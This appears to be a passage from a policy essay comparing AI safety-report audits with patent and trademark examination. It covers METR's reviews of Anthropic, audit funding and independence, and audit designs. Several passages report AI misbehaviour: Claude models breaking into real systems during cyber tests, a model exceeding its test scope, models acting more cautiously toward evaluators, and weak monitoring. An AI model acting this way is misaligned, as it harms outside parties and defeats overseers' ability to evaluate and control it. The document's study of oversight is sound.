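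Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated this kind of scoring. Their software searched the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety tests and severe risks counted for 45% of the score. The biggest gaps were in documentation of deceptive behavior, hallucinations and child safety.

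xAI scored about 80% in this comparison, 16% from Stelling and colleagues, and came last with Midjourney in the Stanford index. The three studies looked at different documents, and Mamirov and colleagues assessed a later xAI model than the index did. A company can publish detailed test results and still promise very little about what it will do with them. But none of the three scores would change if a company reported that its model had solved 12 of the 200 problems when it had really solved 40.

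Detailed reporting would let outsiders repeat some tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. It found safety information for 75% of the models, but much of this was a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests or the failures found.

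Outsiders cannot test some claims even with access to the model. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why disclosures about training data are hard to verify. A model may have learned from a document without reproducing it, so questioning the model cannot reliably show whether the developer left the document off its list of training data. Checking the list would require the developer's own records.

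### What reviewers learned from private evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the models automating research and development. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but that it agreed because of later evidence, including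 its own tests of the model.

Judged in the same terms as the weapons-test report, Anthropic's public report reached a conclusion that was probably right, but one figure was wrong and the supporting work was inadequate. A check for completeness would not have shown any of this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published an updated review to cover the changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims in it, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal version of this section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,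 Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

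The reason a model's risk is low affects how safe the next model is likely to be. If a company's model solves only 12 of the 200 weapons problems because it isn't capable enough, a later model may solve 100. Someone who read only the public version of Anthropic's report could correctly conclude that the risk is low, but wrongly credit the safeguards and so expect later models to be safe too.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find gaps in the argument but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out, much like a patent examiner who has only the prior art that the applicant submitted.

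METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Whether a company has crossed its own threshold is a question for a compliance auditor, and METR could not settle it here even with a great deal of private evidence.

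In its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, though in May it did so because of evidence from outside the report. Three reviews of one company cannot show how often outside reviewers would overturn a developer's conclusion. Anthropic also volunteered for review, and companies with more to hide are less likely to do so.

Sharing evidence with an outsider can also lead a company to correct its own account. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic staff found the set in August while assembling material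 for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident if it had not had to prepare files for METR.

In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic had disabled the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

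### Who controls the outside reviews

Most outside assessments have used only public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers who give private access usually negotiate individual contracts, which the public seldom sees, and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best practice of January 2026, when reviewers still relied heavily on what the company told them. At level 4, an auditor could rule out major deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

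METR's terms vary between projects, but it usually publishes them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold (METR, 2026).

| Assessment | What METR had | Who controlled publication |
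|---|---|---|
| Agents inside four companies, February–March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence appeared |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Access to the model over ten business days, with no payment | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it did neither |
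| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic cannot veto publication; it can redact specified categories |

Under the November terms, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

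The terms for the embedded team should reduce this problem. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would let METR say publicly whether a redaction was justified. Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Its criteria for independence require, among other things, that evaluators hold no equity in the company under review and do not depend on it financially.

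Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR falls short of the independence expected of accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

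METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against the charge that its review was friendly. The point about authority is harder to answer. When its budget was short, the US patent office tended to favor applicants who brought in more fees. METR worked unpaid on the Opus 5.5 test, but a reviewer invited in by a company can lose its access. That risk may affect how hard a reviewer pushes for more files, even if it never softens a finding.

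Private review can also leave the public knowing less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organizations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly make disclosure private.

### Broken promises and rewritten ones

A company can break a commitment only if the commitment is definite. Stelling and colleagues found a fairly clear breach at xAI, which had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds.

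Critics mostly accuse Anthropic of weakening its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 of the company's framework abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also objected that its separate compliance framework has no binding rules on using models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company's costly safety measures, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for California's law, far outweigh the items Calvin listed.

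Neither change is a breach, because Anthropic rewrote the commitment before it came due. Auditors checking compliance would not flag a change like this, and Zhu's figures show that the company may not identify it in its announcement either.

Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress is closer to an accusation of a misleading statement. Anthropic wrote that the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retracted this, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. If a developer made a similar statement in a California safety report, the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could make it hard to punish, because deciding why a model behaved a certain way takes judgment and Anthropic could point to a real configuration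 error.

Some developers appear to act on their own thresholds. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August after internal tests showed the model had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so the announcement is some evidence that OpenAI took the threshold seriously. But the public knows about the test results and the pause mainly because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

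The breaches that outsiders can document are mostly like xAI's, where a promised document was visibly missing. If a company tested an early, weaker version of its model and reported the result as the final version's, outsiders could not tell from the public record.

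## How far patents and trademarks resemble AI safety reports

AI safety reports resemble trademark applications because the filer produces the evidence. A clothing seller chooses the photograph to send to the trademark office, and a developer chooses the test results to include in its report. Other parts of the comparison are looser. Some differences make examination look more worthwhile for AI than for patents, while others make it look harder. The patent and trademark studies were not about AI safety reports, so applying their findings here is an inference except where a named author makes the link.

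### Ten filings instead of 600,000

The US patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year. Illinois might receive ten audit reports, since its audit duty covers only large frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues give seven examples of companies with safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Ten is a guess that allows for a few companies beyond these seven.

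The small number of filings strengthens the case for examining AI safety reports. An auditor could spend months on each developer, whereas an American patent examiner gets about 19 hours per application. Lemley's argument for light examination is also weaker here, because it depended on there being many patents that never matter to anyone, while each AI safety report concerns a model that a large company is selling or using.

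The small number of safety reports also has drawbacks. Writing a standard and training people to apply it costs about as much for ten filings as for ten thousand. Frakes and Wasserman could measure the effect of hurried examination because they had 1.4 million patent applications to compare. With ten reports a year, it would take decades to learn whether auditors were catching anything.

Auditors would also depend on very few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields treat an audit firm's independence as threatened when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers would almost certainly exceed those shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

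### Harm that a court cannot undo

A bad patent mostly costs money, and a court or patent office can cancel it. The state AI laws aim to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and harm such as the release of a pathogen can't be undone. Examination is worth paying for only to the extent that a later challenge would come too late, which it usually would for harm of this kind. This is the strongest reason to examine AI reports more carefully than patents.

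Other industries accepted outside checks for the same reason, though usually after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US required drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after a product called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, and required them to prove that their drugs worked only after the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961.

Some AI mistakes are easier to reverse than a bad patent. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards within hours, while a challenger may wait years for a court to annul a patent. The developer loses that option once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing proposal for models whose weights stay private, and much of it therefore does not apply to the models that are hardest to recall.

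The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to examine a report before the model is released. Illinois requires an audit once a year, so a developer could release a model in February without anyone outside the company looking at its tests until the following winter.

### A duty instead of a right

Inventors choose to apply for patents and tend to claim as much as the examiner will allow, whereas AI developers file safety reports because the law requires it and gain little from the filing itself. Nobody therefore has a reason to flood a regulator with worthless safety reports, as copyists did with patents at the US State Department before 1836 and subsidized firms did in China. The need to screen out worthless filings is one of the main arguments for examining patents, and it is weaker for AI safety reports.

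Developers are tempted to promise too little. A LessWrong post, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, makes this point about New York, where a developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so the legally safest framework is one that is easy to follow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input" and says that auditors cannot meaningfully audit such statements. In patent law, a claim that is too vague or narrow is worth less to its owner, so inventors have some reason to be precise. The state AI laws contain no similar reward for precision. An examiner of safety frameworks would do more good than a patent examiner if able to judge whether a framework is adequate, but less if limited to checking compliance.

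An unfavourable decision also has different consequences. A patent office that refuses an application withholds the patent the applicant wants, but a regulator that found fault with a safety report might fine the developer, which would keep its model. New York and Illinois do make release depend on filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only ownership and contact details.

Safety audits could become something developers seek for their own benefit, like a patent or trademark, as well as a duty. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI services for sensitive uses, and expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. A good audit report would then be worth money, which would give developers a reason to welcome auditors but also to look for lenient ones.

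### Challengers with no case and no documents

Rivals and accused infringers challenge bad patents, though less often than they should. AI safety reports have no such challengers, because the state laws governing them leave enforcement to the attorney general.

An outsider would also struggle to find the evidence needed to check an AI safety report. A patent office publishes the application, and anyone can buy the folding pedal or search for the old leaflet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' reports from public records requests, and lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted the auditor's notes and working papers, in case officials obtain them.

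Kieff argued that courts can judge a patent more cheaply than examiners because rivals hold the best evidence. The developer holds nearly all the evidence about an AI safety report, so his argument favors examination there. Somebody must have the power to inspect the developer's records before any challenge can begin.

The AI laws provide for one source of information that patent offices lack, the developer's own staff. Developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel inside the company. In California and Illinois, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who overhears that the testers used an old version of the model would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Rivals also know how to test each other's models, and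 OpenAI and Anthropic have done so by agreement, but a company that found a false claim this way could only publish it or tell the authorities.

### No agreed test of adequate safety

A patent examiner compares a claim with the prior art. Patent offices often disagree about the result, but their examiners know what to compare. An AI auditor judging adequacy has no equivalent of the prior art to compare against.

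Opponents of the Illinois bill made this their main argument. Bos (2026), testifying for the trade association NetChoice in *Opposition Testimony*, told legislators that AI safety auditors had no recognized certification standards, licensing or oversight, so developers would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits". She asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe is reasonable. She was questioning a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which is not in the version of the bill that the Senate had passed five days earlier. But any law that required auditors to judge adequacy would have to define what level of risk is reasonable.

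NetChoice has an interest in the outcome, but supporters of auditing agree with part of its case. Brundage and colleagues write that no set of criteria for frontier AI audits is universally accepted or detailed enough. The first standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, covers matters such as their independence, their access and what they disclose, but does not specify how safe a model should be.

The NYU center calls the objection weak because the Illinois audit tests only compliance and does not begin until 2028. Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different audits. The missing standard seriously weakens the case for letting an examiner block a release on grounds of adequacy, but hardly affects the case for testing truth and compliance.

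States disagree about whether standards or audits should come first. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier draft of SB 53 postponed its audit requirement to 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two further bills, which CIO Dive describes as setting rules for how outside organizations can verify AI systems and creating a state registry of auditors. MLex (2026) contrasts this approach with the Illinois mandate, which the NYU center expects to produce both auditors and standards. The center may be right, but a deadline can also produce auditors who only check formalities, and no state has tried either approach long enough to show which happens.

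### The experts work for the filers

Patent examiners usually know less about an invention than its inventor, but they still find prior art that defeats it. AI auditors face a bigger gap. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, accept that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management, while officials verify the companies' statements about it. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The contributors' later moves show how small the field is. One writer has gone to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

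In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also says auditors need to talk to people, since an auditor with a million documents and no guide to them gets nothing done. If he is right, a full audit needs many of the specialists developers are competing to hire.

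Many of those specialists own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit. They would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings, because a complete ban might leave too few people. They also warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to work on the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits. Patent examiners don't face this risk, because a disappointed applicant appeals the decision instead of suing the examiner.

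An invention also stays the same during a patent examination, whereas developers update their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They expect a company's governance to change more slowly, so a yearly audit is better for checking, for example, whether senior staff can stop a release than for assessing a model's current abilities.

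Unlike the documents a patent examiner reads, a model can also behave differently for the auditor. Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously.

These problems lower the share of faults that an examiner would catch, though not to zero. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

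### What the cost formula gives for AI

In the formula used earlier for patents, examination saves *N* × *b* × *d* × *h* × *H* and costs *N* × *c* + *W*. Nobody can say what share of AI safety reports is bad (*b*) or what share of the bad ones would lead to harm (*h*). But *N* × *b* × *h* is just the number of disasters a year that would result from faulty filings if nobody examined them. Calling that number *Y*, examination is worth its cost when

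*Y* × *d* × *H* > *N* × *c* + *W*

Every figure below is an assumption chosen for illustration, not an estimate from any source:

- *N*, the number of filings: ten developers, each examined once a year
- *c*, the cost of one examination: $5 million, which would pay ten specialists $400,000 each and cover $1 million of the developer's own staff time
- *W*, the cost of wrongful refusals: $20 million a year, from one mistaken finding every two years that costs a developer $40 million
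- *d*, the share of the dangerous faults that examiners catch and the developer fixes in time: half
- *H*, the cost of one disaster: $10 billion, ten times the property damage at which the state laws call an incident catastrophic.

Examination then costs $70 million a year and saves $5 billion for each disaster it prevents. It breaks even when faulty filings would otherwise lead to one such disaster about every 70 years. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

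| Assumption changed | Examination pays if, without it, faulty filings would cause a disaster at least once every |
|---|---|
| None | 70 years |
| A disaster costs $1 billion | 7 years |
| A disaster costs $1 trillion | 7,000 years |
| Examiners catch 5% of the dangerous faults | 7 years |
| An examination costs $50 million | 10 years |
| A mistaken finding costs $1 billion | 9 years |

The size of the worst disaster matters most, because reasonable guesses about it differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic should favor examination even if the chance is remote, while someone who expects nothing worse than a billion-dollar cyberattack should favor it only if such attacks would be frequent. The cost of examination matters less, unless a proper audit needs a team to match the developer's. For a developer at the $500 million threshold in the state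 laws, $5 million is 1% of yearly revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. The row with a $1 billion mistake shows why giving examiners the power to block a release is riskier than letting them publish findings.

The calculation leaves out smaller harms, which would add to the savings. It also leaves out the cost of writing a standard, but spending $100 million on one, spread over ten years, would only move the first row from 70 years to about 60.

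Part of Lemley's argument applies to safety reports, since most faulty ones, like most bad patents, will probably never hurt anyone. But he could recommend leaving bad patents alone because a court would look closely at any that an owner tried to enforce, whereas nothing guarantees that anyone will look closely at a safety report before a disaster.

The Illinois audit is probably closer to the row where examiners catch 5% of the faults, because a compliance auditor cannot object to a reckless threshold. It should also be cheaper than a full examination. If it cost $1 million per developer and mistaken findings cost nothing, it would break even at a rate of one $10 billion disaster every 50 years, so even a weak audit could be worth its price. It would still prevent only a tenth as many disasters as the examination in the first row.

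## Ways of combining self-declaration with examination

The strongest argument for accepting safety reports as filed is that a weak audit might do harm, a risk the cost calculation for AI left out. The choice between designs depends partly on how seriously lawmakers take that risk.

### The case for accepting reports as filed

Readers are cautious about a report they know nobody has checked, but an auditor's signature removes much of that caution, even if the auditor read only what the company handed over. Before 1836, American patent buyers similarly trusted the government seal on void patents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been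 too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A clean audit might also help a developer in court, since California exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Good auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees. If every developer needed an examination at once, auditors would have to turn work away or hurry. Patent examiners granted more patents when they were hurried. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing center, wrote in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing rapidly but the capacity to check them is not.

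Auditors also lack an agreed standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that there is little agreement on the key risks and that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. Speed matters too, because a finding that takes six months may describe a model the company has since replaced.

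Audits could make the records they examine worse, because employees who expect an outsider to read their notes may write fewer of them. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report can guide regulators and be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege.

### The case for examining every report

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about its model, so a false report can go undetected indefinitely if nobody else has a right to see the records. Fines under the state laws are too small to deter a developer that has a lot to gain from lying. Some of the harm from false reports would be irreversible, and there are only about ten large developers, so cost is a poor reason to exempt any of them from examination.

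Voluntary review doesn't fill the gap, because the company with the most to hide is the least likely to invite an auditor, and only a compulsory examination reaches it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that makers of cars, aircraft and drugs cannot certify their own safety. The comparison is a little unfair, since those industries have had decades to work out what a crash test or a drug trial should measure, but checking whether a developer's model really solved 12 of 200 weapons problems doesn't require that much groundwork.

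Most of the arguments for accepting unaudited reports apply only to audits that are narrow, hurried, or meant to judge whether the safety work is adequate. But the shortage of auditors affects every audit, so lawmakers have to decide where to use the few available.

### Random audits

With random audits, an office checks only a few filings, but any filer could be audited. This seems to deter inaccurate claims only partly, since about half of the US trademark owners audited this way had to delete goods or services from their registrations.

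It makes more sense to audit every AI developer on a random selection of its claims than to audit a random selection of developers. If each audit cost $1 million, auditing three of the ten developers instead of all ten would save only $7 million a year, and the other seven would know by January that they would not be audited before the next draw.

Suppose a developer's framework and reports contain 400 statements that an auditor could check against records, and she picks 20 at random after the developer files them. If 20 of the 400 are false, she has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false statement. If only one is false, the chance is 5%. Random sampling will therefore probably catch a company that makes many false statements, but it will usually miss a single important lie. The auditor should always check the few claims that the release decision depends on, such as the 12 out of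 200 figure and the version of the model that staff tested, and sample the rest. One false answer should lead to a check of every statement, as in the trademark audits.

A developer could reduce its exposure by making fewer checkable statements. It could also prepare convincing records, as some trademark applicants did with false invoices. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling a company's logs directly and comparing its public documents with its private ones, which makes it harder to mislead an auditor with specially prepared records.

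### Examination before anyone relies on a report

Owners of Japanese utility models and Australian innovation patents needed an examiner's assessment only before enforcing their rights, so examiners did no work on most Japanese utility models.

A regulator could likewise accept every safety report but require an examination before the developer used it for certain purposes, such as winning a government contract, satisfying an insurer, or claiming good faith in court. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring examination for government contracts, with the strictest requirements for health and defense. That rule would not cover developers that don't sell to governments, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, may put little priority on releasing products.

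The patent precedent fits AI badly in one respect. An unexamined patent does much of its damage when the owner enforces it, which is when the examiner reviews it. A dangerous model can hurt people even if no one relies on its safety report, so examination on request protects customers much better than it protects bystanders.

Examining reports only on request leaves room for bluffing. Australian patent owners could leave a patent uncertified while competitors worried about it. Similarly, a developer could advertise that it had filed its safety report with the state and never ask for an examination, so a law that made examination optional would need to restrict such advertising.

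### Closer review of riskier models

Tu and Lemley's proposal to examine drug patents more closely depends on the patent office being able to tell early which patents will matter. AI developers accept a version of this idea. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), wrote in its report on outside assessments that the right mix depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold and where the company deploys it.

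For the riskiest models, an examiner could work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's, assess the company continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and whether the models' aims match what their developers intended.

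Deciding which models count as risky is the difficult part. The American laws go by the computing power used in training, which is hard to disguise. But Brundage and colleagues warn about measures tied to one stage of training, because developers now get more of a model's ability from later training and from the computing power it uses while answering. Test results measure the danger more directly, but the developer runs the tests. If a score of 40 out of 200 would trigger a long review, staff have a reason not to try hard to get the model to that score.

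An outsider should therefore run the test that triggers an examination, or the trigger should be an event that the developer can't easily adjust, such as a release or a serious incident. The trigger should also cover models that the company uses only internally. Otherwise the examiner may spend months on the public product while the company uses a riskier version internally.

### A window for outside objections

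Europe's window for opposing patents drew more objections to those that later mattered in court. Under a similar system for AI, a developer might have to publish its safety report 30 days before release, and the regulator might have to answer any objections.

Few outsiders would have the evidence to object, so they would need temporary access to the model and protection from lawsuits and account suspensions. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protection for good-faith testing, provided researchers responsibly disclose what they find.

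An objection should only have to persuade the regulator to investigate. Requiring outsiders to prove their case would bring back the free-rider problem that protects bad patents. Competitors might use objections to hold up a release, much as some challengers file repeated petitions against one patent. To prevent that, the release should go ahead when the objection window closes unless the regulator has found the objection serious. The window would still delay harmless models by a month, so it would be better to reserve it for riskier ones.

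### Penalties for false statements

Trademark applicants declare under penalty of perjury that they are using the mark, but many have still sent fake photographs. The threat of prosecution deters few people who don't expect anyone to check.

Checking is not enough either if the fine is small. Suppose a false report is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of exposure is 25%. The fine must then exceed $200 million, or 1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, to make the false report unprofitable. EU fines can be that high. New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which would not deter that report even if audits made exposure certain. Lawmakers who want audits to change behavior should tie the fine to revenue.

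Heavier fines would push companies toward vaguer reports, since nobody can prove that "we take biological risk seriously" is false. A law with large penalties therefore needs to specify what a report must contain, including the number of tests, the scores and the model version. A named person should also sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Illinois requires the auditor's signature, and the same reasoning applies to the executive responsible for the report.

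### Labels and lists of changes

A label could state what people outside the company had checked. For the weapons report, it might read, "Complete: confirmed by the agency. True: auditor checked 20 of 400 statements. Adequate: not assessed." Switzerland will need something similar if it offers examined and unexamined patents side by side, as its parliament has voted to do.

A label costs almost nothing and would reduce false assurance. Companies could still get an easy part of their work checked and advertise the whole as "audited". Avani Desai, the head of an assurance firm, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and says reports should make their scope and limits clear (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The label should also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change, such as when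 the company alters the model or its safety settings.

Requiring developers to list every change to their safety frameworks would add little work. A patent owner can amend a granted patent only through a patent office or a court, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions omitted 30% of the material changes.

A duty to disclose changes would require the developer to publish a marked-up copy of each new version of its safety document, with a reason for every material change. The regulator would keep the old versions and could use software to compare them with the new ones in seconds, so any changes the developer left out would be easy to find. Because a developer could defeat a simple comparison by rewriting the whole document or moving commitments elsewhere, it should also list each commitment and say whether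 it was kept unchanged, strengthened, weakened, moved or dropped. These records would not show whether the company follows its commitments, but an auditor needs to know what the commitments were to check that properly.

### Who examines, and who pays

In Illinois the developer picks and pays its auditor each year, so it can replace one whose report it dislikes. The state bans fees that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is necessary but insufficient, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

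The White House accord has fewer safeguards than the Illinois rules, which at least require expertise, bar financial interests and fix what the audit covers. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could review controls it had helped to design. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

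Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could not look for a lenient auditor, and auditors would not have to please a developer to get their next assignment. However, companies would choose whether to pay the fees, so those most in need of scrutiny could stay out. A state that already requires an audit could prevent this by making developers use the clearinghouse's auditors.

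Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and the industry as a whole through a levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when an assessment is wrong. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Money should not be the obstacle, since ten audits at $1 million each would cost 0.2% of the combined revenue of ten companies that only just met the $500 million threshold.

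Accrediting assessors would raise quality but could shrink an already small pool of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee assessors. Brundage and colleagues would keep the pool large enough by letting unaccredited specialists do limited tasks under an accredited lead auditor and by training academic researchers for the work.

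A public office has no clients to lose, and it can have more resources than a nonprofit. When Brundage and colleagues compared the UK AI Security Institute with much smaller nonprofits, it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But public offices face other pressures. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The US patent office granted more patents to profitable applicants when it was short of money. Public examiners therefore still need secure funding and protection from interference.

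Whoever the examiner is, there should be a rule for when a developer withholds records, because otherwise a company can gain from being slow to hand them over. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can mean three weeks of questioning a model or years spent inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies these levels to the developer that reported 12 correct answers out of 200. The readiness dates are estimates from January 2026, and the later ones assumed large investments soon after. The costs are also rough estimates.

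| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could establish | What could escape her | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model shows no obvious weapons ability when she runs her own tests | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
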